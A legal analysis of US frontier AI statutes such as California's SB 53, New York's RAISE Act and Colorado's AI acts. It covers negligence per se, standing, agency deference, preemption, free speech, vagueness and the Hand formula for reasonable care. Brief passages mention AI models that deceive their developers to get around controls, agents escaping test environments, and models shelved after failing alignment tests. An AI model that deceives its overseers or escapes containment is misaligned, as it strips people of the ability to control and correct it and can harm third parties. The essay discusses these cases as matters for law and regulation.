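SB 53 raises a similar problem because its frameworks deal only with mass-casualty or billion-dollar incidents. If an escaped worm ruins millions of machines, each owner can argue that the legislature meant to prevent this type of event. If it ruins one clinic's computers, the developer will argue that the act was not meant to prevent losses that small. The clinic's best reply is that the negligence per se test depends on the type of event, here an uncontrolled cyberattack, and that the size of the damage is partly luck. A judge could accept either argument. The protected-class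 requirement should be easier to meet because the act is meant to protect the public at large, though some courts are reluctant to apply negligence per se to a class that broad.

A harder objection is that SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, while negligence per se depends on the legislature having decided what careful conduct is. Courts have disagreed about whether patients can sue medical device manufacturers for failing to report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. A California appeals court allowed such a claim in *Coleman v. Medtronic* (2014). The Arizona Supreme Court rejected one in *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), reasoning that the agency had no obligation to pass the reports on to patients.

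The *Conklin* objection would apply strongly to a claim over a missing SB 53 incident report. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, are exempt from the state's public records law and appear in public only in an anonymised annual summary. A victim would have to prove that the office would have acted on the report in time to prevent the injury.

Departing from a framework is a better basis for the claim, because the statute regulates conduct by requiring the developer to "implement" and "comply with" it. But the developer, not the legislature, chose what the framework requires. If every departure created a presumption of negligence, the developer with the most ambitious framework would face the most liability. A California judge will probably let the jury consider the departure as evidence of carelessness but not instruct it to presume negligence. Following a modest framework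 won't protect a developer from a negligence claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient.

Other states give the violation different weight. In New York, breaking a state statute that sets a specific duty is negligence in itself, while breaking an agency's regulation is only some evidence of it. Illinois courts treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

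### Suing before any harm has happened

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court order can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses seek damages. The other 6,332 could not seek damages for the risk that someone might see their reports. But the Court accepted that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can ask for an injunction.

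Plaintiffs have met that test by quantifying their risk. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule that allowed continued use of a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The evidence put each person's lifetime risk of a resulting non-fatal skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000, and the group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to get it. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this was enough. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a catastrophe involving a frontier model. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* raises the possibility of suing based on AI executives' own warnings, but the lawyers quoted in its headline advise "Not So Fast". Those warnings are good evidence that a danger is foreseeable but weak evidence that it is imminent for a particular plaintiff.

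State courts don't have to follow the federal standing test, but California's statutes set their own limits on who can sue. A UCL plaintiff must have lost money or property, and a private person suing over a public nuisance must have suffered a special injury. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a UCL case, the state's supreme court accepted that a doctors' group had lost money or property when its staff spent time responding to an insurer's policy. A security non-profit that diverted staff to deal with a developer's escaped agents could make the same argument.

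The state can seek SB 53 penalties or ask a court to stop a threatened nuisance before any injury occurs. Most rulings on risks that have not yet caused harm will therefore come from suits by public officials.

### When judges defer to an agency

For forty years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous federal statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can take an agency's expertise into account. The Court also recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, including by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would probably have such discretion in setting minimum requirements for frameworks.

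*Loper Bright* interpreted a federal statute on judicial review, so it doesn't bind state courts reading state laws. California courts defer to agencies on a sliding scale, which the state supreme court set out in *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha was disputing a tax on instruments it had given away, and the tax board relied on summaries of its own lawyers' opinions. The court held that a formal regulation made under power from the legislature gets strong deference, while the weight given to an agency's opinion about what a law means depends on the circumstances. The opinion gets more weight if the subject is technical, if senior officials considered it carefully and if the agency has been consistent.

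California judges will interpret most of SB 53 with little agency guidance to defer to. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to designate federal incident-reporting rules as acceptable substitutes. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature but cannot adopt them. The attorney general will offer interpretations in briefs written to win a case, and courts give such positions little weight.

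New York has given its regulator more power. The New York State Senate's *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the act, though Davis Polk notes that the office must first give notice and take public comments. Under *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual* (1980), decided by the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, New York courts defer to an agency when interpreting a statute requires operational knowledge, but not when it only requires working out what legislators meant. A rule on what it means to describe a safety practice "in detail" would probably get deference, because the office will know what useful frameworks look like.

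A rule requiring new safeguards would be much riskier. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the governor suggested the state could require an AI "kill switch". Developers would challenge such a rule by citing the repeal of the RAISE Act's safeguards duty and *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). In that case, the Court of Appeals struck down a health council's ban on indoor smoking because the council had made policy trade-offs that belonged to legislators, who had repeatedly failed to agree on them. The office could respond with a 2022 decision in which the same court upheld a rule by the office's own department requiring insurance agents to act in their customers' best interests. But that rule rested on broad powers over insurance, and the RAISE Act gives the office much narrower powers over AI, so a kill switch requirement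 would probably need a new statute.

### Federal judges reading state law

Injury suits between citizens of different states often end up in federal court. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), federal judges in these cases have had to apply state law as the state's highest court would. If that court has not ruled on the question, the judge must predict how it would rule, using its earlier decisions and those of the state's lower appeals courts.

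A federal court's prediction about state law can be wrong. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, predicted that Arizona law would allow a patient to sue over a manufacturer's failure to report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. Five years later, the Arizona Supreme Court held in *Conklin* that the Ninth Circuit was wrong. A federal ruling on SB 53 could last for years and then lose its authority in the same way.

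Federal appeals courts can avoid predicting how a state's highest court would read a law by asking that court directly, which is called certifying a question. California, New York and Illinois all allow this, but not for federal trial judges, who will have to predict. Federal courts can hear state-law suits between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen, so an attorney general's suit under state law alone will normally stay in state court. For this reason, and because state appeals courts have the final word on state law, an early state appellate ruling on SB 53 deserves more weight than a federal one.

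### Defences that could end the case first

A developer might defeat a claim without any ruling on its duty by showing that federal law preempts, or overrides, the state law. Preemption can occur when Congress expressly displaces state laws, when it regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for them, or when a state law conflicts with a federal one. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that does any of these things. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 called for action against "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, potentially including lawsuits against states, according to Davis Polk. But an executive order of this kind only directs federal officials, who would need to base such a lawsuit on a federal statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution to win.

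Federal inaction is not enough to preempt state-law claims either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a widower sue an engine maker for leaving off a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require guards on motorboats.

Congress could quickly change which claims are available. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal to bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." That wording would almost certainly suspend SB 53's framework duties, and a UCL claim that borrowed them would probably fail too. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI, so an injured person's suit would have a better chance of surviving. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it "strictly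 conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer with military contracts may try to use the second exception, but it would have to identify a contract term it could not obey without violating the act.

The First Amendment is a more immediate defence, because SB 53 makes companies publish things. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient towards laws that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products. They are much stricter when a law makes a company give opinions on contested subjects. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit found two California laws probably unconstitutional on that basis. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, and the law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to report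 whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

Developers will say that deciding whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk" is also a contested opinion. The state can persuasively answer that a framework describes how a company tests and secures its own technology, which is closer to a factory's safety plan than to a view about which speech is hateful. SB 53 also lets the company choose and report its own thresholds. The publication duties will therefore probably survive, but xAI's pending appeal over California's training-data law could change that estimate because the Ninth Circuit may use it to explain how these cases apply to AI companies.

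The ban on misleading statements is least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge when the state applies it to marketing, because misleading commercial speech is unprotected. An executive's magazine essay about whether AI will end civilisation has more protection, so a judge may read the ban narrowly to avoid punishing it.

In injury suits, developers may argue that a model's output is protected speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot. The argument would be even weaker in a suit over a model that broke into a server.

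If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, SB 53's severability clause would keep the rest of the act in force as far as possible. Incident reporting and employee protections could operate without published frameworks. The duty to follow a framework might also survive, but the state would have to persuade a judge that legislators wanted companies to follow their frameworks even if they no longer had to publish them.

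## Testing whether the wording is too vague to enforce

A developer that loses on preemption and free speech can still argue that nobody could have known what the law required. The Constitution's guarantee of due process stops a state from punishing people under a law so unclear that they have to guess at its meaning. Lawyers call such a law void for vagueness. Vagueness challenges to business regulation usually fail, though phrases like "unreasonable risk" may seem easy to attack. Courts that have struck down laws based on what was "reasonable" have rarely done so because of that word alone.

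### How a vagueness challenge works

A challenger can win by showing a lack of *fair notice*, meaning that an ordinary person couldn't have told what the law prohibited. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside a federal agency's findings that two television networks had broadcast indecent material, because the agency had announced a stricter policy only after the broadcasts.

A challenger can also win by showing that the law invites *arbitrary enforcement*. In *Papachristou v. Jacksonville* (1972), the Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance that covered "rogues and vagabonds" and people who strolled about without a lawful purpose. Police could use it to arrest almost anyone they disliked.

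A *facial* challenge attacks the law itself, and if it succeeds, the state can't enforce the law against anyone. In an *as-applied* challenge, a company argues only that the law was unclear about the company's conduct. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, and the developer releases the model with no safeguards. That developer could not win an as-applied challenge to a ban on "unreasonable risk", even though the ban may be unclear in harder cases.

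xAI learned how demanding an as-applied challenge can be from its failed attempt to block California's training-data disclosure law. Judge Jesus Bernal ruled against the company in March 2026, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI complained that the law didn't define "dataset", but the judge observed that the company had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. xAI also objected that the law's list of topics to disclose was not exhaustive. The judge replied that a law can be clear enough with no list at all, so an incomplete one was probably sufficient. And when xAI asked whether the law covered systems licensed from other companies, he declined to answer because xAI hadn't alleged that it had any.

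The judge was ruling on an early motion and left open whether evidence about how the industry uses these terms would change the result. But a developer challenging SB 53 should expect similar treatment. It will need to identify a real decision it can't make because of the wording.

The leading case on business regulation is *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). A village near Chicago required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers sued before the village could enforce the ordinance. The Supreme Court upheld it and explained what makes judges more or less tolerant of vague wording:

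- Judges are more lenient with economic regulation, because businesses can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means.
- They tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil.
- A requirement that the defendant knew or intended something can make up for unclear wording.
- They are stricter when a law threatens speech or another constitutional right.

The first two considerations strongly favour the frontier AI laws, because the state penalties are civil and fall only on large companies with plenty of lawyers. The third does not help much, since the duty to follow a framework has no intent requirement. The fourth matters mainly for the publication duties and the ban on misleading statements.

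The size of the penalty may matter too. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2018 opinion that the more severe a civil penalty is, the clearer the warning must be. A developer facing the nine-figure penalties possible under SB 1047 would therefore have had a better argument for strict review than one facing SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

### Why some "reasonableness" laws fell

In *Nash v. United States* (1913), officers of a turpentine company challenged their convictions for conspiracy under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court had recently read the act to forbid only unreasonable restraints of trade, and the officers argued that people could now go to prison for misjudging what was reasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that they could, but wrote that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on correctly estimating "some matter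 of degree". In homicide cases, for example, a defendant who misjudged a danger can be executed. The Court upheld the act but reversed the convictions because of errors at trial.

Eight years later, in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), the Court struck down a wartime statute that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. Prosecutors had charged a St Louis grocer over the price of sugar. The statute did not specify whether a jury should compare that price with the grocer's costs, prices before the war or what customers could afford. Lower-court judges applying it had reached conflicting results.

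In *Cline v. Frink Dairy* (1927), the Court also struck down a Colorado antitrust law that allowed businesses to combine if they otherwise couldn't earn a "reasonable profit". Chief Justice William Howard Taft distinguished the Sherman Act because its standard had roots in the common law. Under the Colorado law, a jury deciding what profit was reasonable would have to settle a question of economic policy.

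A later case shows that the word "unreasonable" doesn't by itself make a law too vague. *United States v. National Dairy Products* (1963) concerned a federal ban on selling at "unreasonably low prices" to destroy competition, which sounds at least as vague as the sugar law. The government had accused the dairy company of selling milk below cost to drive out local rivals, and the Court upheld the ban as applied to those allegations. Cost gave the jury something to compare the price with, and the required purpose protected sellers who had merely misjudged the market.

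A standard tends to survive a vagueness challenge if judges have something to measure conduct against. "Reasonable care" easily meets that test, because courts have been deciding negligence cases for centuries. Judges have also used it to uphold vaguer wording. In *Ray Evers Welding v. OSHRC* (1980), a federal appeals court considered a regulation that required "appropriate" protective equipment on building sites wherever conditions were hazardous. The court upheld the wording by asking what hazards a reasonable person familiar with the industry would have recognised.

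A federal judge hearing a challenge to SB 53 can only predict whether California's courts would narrow an unclear phrase. Developers will therefore probably prefer to bring vagueness challenges early and in federal court, before a state court has clarified the wording.

Developers' best recent evidence that such wording is too vague comes from Arkansas. Act 901, a 2025 statute, made social media platforms liable for designs that they "should have known through the exercise of reasonable care" would cause a user to develop an eating disorder or buy illegal drugs, among other harms. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the act in December 2025, in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). TechRadar's *"Unconstitutional": Federal judge blocks Arkansas social media safety law* reports that he called it "unconstitutionally vague" because it lacked a clear standard of conduct. Axios' *Court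 temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal court found another Arkansas law's ban on practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors probably vague too.

These rulings are a warning to drafters, but they don't show that "reasonable care" is itself too vague. In Act 901, the phrase described only what a platform should have known. The act didn't specify what precautions platforms had to take, and a platform's liability depended on how an individual user reacted. The act also regulated how platforms present speech and carried criminal as well as civil penalties. A duty to take reasonable care in securing a model against theft would have none of those weaknesses.

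### Grading the risk of an imagined case

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the case developers are most likely to cite against a ban on "unreasonable risk". A federal statute required at least 15 years in prison for anyone who illegally possessed a gun and had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Violent felonies included any crime involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

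Under the Court's precedents, the sentencing judge had to imagine the "ordinary case" of possessing a shotgun and decide how dangerous that was, without considering what Johnson had done with his. An owner might keep the gun in a cupboard or carry it to a drug deal, and nobody had a method for deciding which was the ordinary case. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the clause left uncertain both how to estimate the risk of a crime and how much risk was enough. The Court struck down the clause after four earlier attempts to make sense of it.

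*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended this reasoning to immigration. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions, under a statute covering crimes that by their nature involve a "substantial risk" of force. Deportation is a civil matter, but the Court applied the strict test it uses for criminal laws because the consequences are so severe. A legislature therefore can't guarantee lenient review by labeling a penalty civil.

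The most useful passage in the vagueness cases for anyone defending an AI risk ban is Scalia's answer to the government in *Johnson*. The government had warned that striking down the clause would endanger dozens of laws with phrases such as "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk". Scalia replied that nearly all of those laws require a court to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did on a particular occasion, and he quoted Holmes's "matter of degree" passage from *Nash* to support them.

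A court applying the "unreasonable risk" ban in New York's original RAISE Act would have considered a real model, with its test results and its safeguards on the day of release, and would not have had to imagine a typical one. The ban therefore avoided the main flaw in the clause struck down in *Johnson*.

The statute didn't avoid all of the vagueness that Justice Scalia criticized in Johnson v. United States. If a critical harm hasn't happened, someone has to imagine who will use the model and for what. The state's expert might picture a trained biologist with a laboratory, and the developer's expert a curious student with a kitchen. Their estimates of the risk could differ a thousandfold even if they agree about what the model can do. Judging the risk of possessing a short-barreled shotgun raised a similar problem in Johnson. The statute also gave no figure for how much risk was too much,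 which was Scalia's second complaint.

Evidence can narrow the disagreement, which it couldn't do in *Johnson*. Developers can measure how much a model helps people with different levels of skill, and courts can look at how people have misused similar models. A drafter can narrow the disagreement further by stating whose misuse counts and requiring the court to assess the model with its safeguards in place. Without those additions, a risk ban would probably still survive a vagueness challenge, but it would be easier to attack than a duty of reasonable care.

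### Data security: a valid standard and an unenforceable order

Data security is the closest modern comparison, because regulators there have enforced a very general standard against companies facing technical threats that change quickly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices. The statutory test doesn't mention security measures such as passwords or firewalls. It treats a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

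The FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card data from more than 619,000 customers (*FTC v. Wyndham*, 2015). The FTC alleged that fraud losses exceeded $10.6 million and that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points in its network. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what security the law required.

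The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected that argument. Wyndham wanted the FTC to show that the company could have known the agency's interpretation with "ascertainable certainty", a demanding test that courts use when they defer to an agency's reading of the law. But Wyndham had also insisted that the court interpret the statute for itself, so the court held that it had to ask only whether Wyndham could reasonably have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unlawful. Wyndham fairly clearly could have, at least after the second break-in. The FTC had also published a guide to data security in 2007 and had brought complaints against other companies for similar failures.

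The same lenient test should apply in most suits under the frontier AI laws, since state attorneys general have no special authority to interpret them. New York may be an exception, because a developer can argue for the stricter test if the state's new AI office writes rules and then penalises the developer under the office's own reading of them.

*Wyndham* is a limited precedent. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the FTC had alleged security practices that almost anyone would consider poor. The court accepted that close cases would arise but held that due process doesn't entitle a company to wording precise enough to eliminate them. A developer that used the best available methods but failed to stop a new kind of attack would have a much better fair-notice argument than Wyndham did.

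Three years later the FTC lost a case on similar law, for a different reason. LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. LimeWire, a file-sharing program installed on its billing manager's computer against company policy, exposed a 1,718-page file with personal information about 9,300 people. The FTC alleged that LabMD's security as a whole was not "reasonable and appropriate", though it could have complained only about LimeWire. It ordered the company to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, under an order that was to last at least until 2036.

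In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018), the federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed, without deciding, that negligent data security can be an unfair practice. It still threw out the Commission's order because the order required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

Tjoflat illustrated the problem by imagining the FTC trying to enforce such an order. The FTC asks a judge to hold LabMD in contempt because its programme lacks some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need "x", and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The order doesn't mention "x", so the judge can't find a violation by clear and convincing evidence, the standard of proof for contempt. If the judge orders LabMD to add "x" anyway, the FTC can return to demand "y" and then "z", until the court is managing the company's data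 security. Each violation, or each day of a continuing one, could cost LabMD up to $41,484.

A standard of care can be clear enough to support liability but too indefinite to serve as a court order. Juries apply such a standard in medical malpractice cases by choosing between opposing experts, but they have to find only that carelessness was more likely than not, and they are deciding whether to compensate someone for a past injury. A judge in a contempt hearing is deciding whether to punish a company for disobeying an order, and the company is entitled to know what the order required.

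The law firm Debevoise pointed out in a client note, *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), that most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements contained similar language. In 2020 the agency announced that it had made its newer orders more specific. They now typically require measures such as encryption, staff training and limits on who can see the data.

The *LabMD* decision doesn't bind California's state courts, which can be more tolerant of vague wording. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a public nuisance case, the California Supreme Court upheld an order that barred gang members from "annoying" or "harassing" people in a San Jose neighbourhood, because the context made the words clear enough. An order requiring an AI developer to maintain "reasonable safeguards" would have no comparable context. A state that wants an enforceable order should ask for specific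 steps, such as keeping agents being tested off the public internet or having an outside firm check the test environment before each run.

### Colorado's "reasonable care" duty

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in 2024, came closer than any frontier AI law to a general duty of care. It would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination". High-risk systems were those used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $20,000.

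xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, and it did attack this duty as vague. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), however, the attack amounts to one short paragraph, which calls "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" "undefined and uncertain". The rest of the vagueness claim mostly concerns other terms. xAI asked, for example, how far back "historical discrimination" goes and how a company could tell which efforts to increase "diversity" the law permitted. It also argued that Colorado's attorney general, who could both write rules under the law and enforce it, might use that power against political opponents.

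The vagueness argument against "reasonable care" would probably have failed. The phrase has an established meaning in negligence law, the penalties were civil, and the attorney general's rules could have added detail. The statute also presumed that a developer that met its other requirements had used reasonable care, unless the state proved otherwise. xAI had a stronger argument about "algorithmic discrimination", because even a careful company needs to know what it is supposed to prevent.

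No court has decided any of this. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing mainly that the law was discriminatory. Three days later, a magistrate judge approved all sides' request to pause enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for an injunction, according to the *xAI v. Weiser* page in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a university database of court cases.

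Colorado then replaced the law before it came into operation (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May (Holland & Knight, 2026). The new act drops the duty of care but keeps duties to disclose information and maintain records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

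The suit is still pending because the pause also covers the replacement law. xAI must file its motion, with an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Those rules were still in draft in October, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records show no motion as of 16 November. If xAI goes ahead, it will have to argue that the new wording is vague, for example the phrase "materially influences" as applied to a system's role in a decision. A ruling on that phrase would offer little guidance on reasonable care.

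Colorado's attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise doesn't bind the state and that nobody has defined those words. A promise of restraint won't make an unclear law constitutional, but examples in a formal rule could help by giving companies notice.

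### Likely rulings on each kind of clause

A civil duty to take reasonable care will almost certainly survive a facial vagueness challenge. As-applied challenges should rarely succeed either. If careful developers couldn't have known that a precaution was necessary, the defendant probably wasn't negligent and can win without making a constitutional argument.

A ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm will probably survive a vagueness challenge if the penalties are civil. The state would be most likely to lose an as-applied challenge if the harm had not occurred, qualified experts disagreed widely about its probability, and the penalty was hundreds of millions of dollars. A criminal version that didn't require the developer to know about the risk would be in serious doubt.

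The duty to follow a published framework will be the hardest for developers to challenge as too vague, because they wrote the framework themselves. But vague promises make it harder to prove that a developer broke them. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards and experts disagree about what was appropriate, the state can still win, because in a civil penalty suit it normally has to show only that a violation was more likely than not. It will need better evidence, though, than it would against a company that promised to run a particular test.

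Of the wording now in force, SB 53's incident-reporting provisions may be the most open to a vagueness challenge. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer normally has 15 days to decide whether to report. Researchers regularly see models behave deceptively in minor ways, but the act does not specify when such behaviour becomes material, and no court has ruled on the question. A judge would probably uphold the clause but refuse to penalise a developer for a debatable decision that it had documented at the time.

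Courts will review the ban on misleading statements more strictly because it regulates speech. The ban should still survive, since courts have long experience with fraud and false advertising and the good-faith exception protects reasonable mistakes.

It is harder to predict how courts would rule on the cost-benefit test in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, because they have no established way to value the benefits of a general-purpose model. That makes the test similar to the sugar law in *Cohen Grocery*, which was struck down for vagueness. Courts would probably uphold the test if the Commerce Department first issued rules explaining how to do the calculation.

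An injunction that simply repeats any of these phrases will probably be unenforceable in federal court and open to challenge in state court, even if the underlying statute is valid.

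## Deciding what reasonable care requires: negligence and products liability

The enacted frontier laws contain no general duty of reasonable care, but judges and juries will still have to decide what a careful developer would have done. They will face that question in negligence suits, when a developer has promised "appropriate" safeguards, and when a developer defends a misleading statement as reasonable.

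### Comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk

On 4 January 1944, wind and tide carried six barges away from a Manhattan pier. One of them, the *Anna C*, ran into a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge near the bottom. Two tugs could have kept it afloat with their pumps, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour.

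In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended. Hand went through about a century of similar cases and found no general rule. He explained that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury or loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

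B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Lawyers now usually apply the formula to one precaution at a time, comparing its cost with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on extra testing before releasing a model. For a disaster that would cost $1 billion, the testing is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. For a disaster that would cost $100 billion, a cut of more than 0.05 percentage points is enough.

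Suppose the developer skips the testing, the $100 billion disaster happens and the victims sue. Their expert estimates that testing would have cut the chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. On those figures, testing would have saved $100 million in expected losses, and the developer was negligent to skip it. The developer's expert estimates a cut from 0.02% to 0.01%, in which case testing would have saved only $10 million and skipping it was reasonable. The experts agree on the cost of the testing and the size of the disaster, and they agree that testing would have halved the risk. They disagree only about whether the risk without testing was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

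Nobody has enough data to rule out a 1 in 500 chance that releasing a frontier model will cause a disaster. By a common statistical rule of thumb, *n* trials without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above 3/*n*. Ruling out that chance would therefore take about 1,500 releases of comparable models without a disaster. Developers have released far fewer frontier models than that, and each differs from the last.

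The burden can be hard to measure too, because it includes more than the developer's expenses. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some from vaccine researchers, and their lost work counts as part of the burden.

Courts mostly don't calculate negligence with the Hand formula. California's standard jury instruction asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation and doesn't mention the formula. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually focus on a precaution that the defendant knew about, could easily afford and didn't take. That approach works even when the probability of harm is unknown. For example, a precaution that costs $100,000 and guards against a $1 billion loss is worth taking if it reduces the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 10,000, and few experts would testify that it didn't. Developers will therefore probably be most exposed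 over cheap precautions, such as keeping a test environment off the public internet, and least exposed over claims that they should have delayed a release by a year.

### What other companies do

In March 1928, a gale sank two coal barges off New Jersey while the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing them from Virginia to New York. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions, the Second Circuit considered whether the tugs should have taken shelter. Four other tows had stopped at a Delaware breakwater after receiving a forecast. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed an even clearer warning that evening because the only radios aboard belonged to their masters and didn't work.

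In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand held the tugs' owner liable for not supplying radios, even though he found that only one company on that coast supplied them. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Since some operators had thought radios necessary, he wrote, the court could say that they were right and the others "too slack".

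Courts have sometimes held even professionals negligent for following their profession's custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court did so with eye doctors who hadn't given a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although their profession didn't routinely test people that young. But Hand thought custom could sometimes be decisive. In *Carroll Towing* he left open whether barge attendants had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that if the harbour's custom was to let them go ashore, that custom should settle the question.

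A company that falls short of its industry's usual precautions is in a much worse position than one that merely matches them. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

Frontier developers are only beginning to form customs. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

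Someone suing a third developer will quote Hand and argue that these two developers were right and the defendant took too little care. The argument is stronger for OpenAI's decision, because any developer can test a finished model and hold it back if it fails. A six-week delay to training is a much larger burden than a radio, which Hand described as cheap and reasonably reliable, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A court will probably let the jury hear about both decisions as evidence of what was possible, without treating either as the minimum required. OpenAI's decision could also count against OpenAI. If it releases a model with similar test results and someone gets hurt, its lawyers will have to explain why the company rejected the earlier one.

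A more formal custom may be coming. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, but a standard doesn't have to be binding to be evidence of reasonable care. A signatory that ignores the minimum standards will struggle to persuade a jury that it was careful. Meeting them will be useful evidence but not a complete defence, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a jury can find that the whole group set its standards too low. A court judging what a developer did in 2026 should ask what was reasonable then, before the standards existed.

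### How people judge reasonableness

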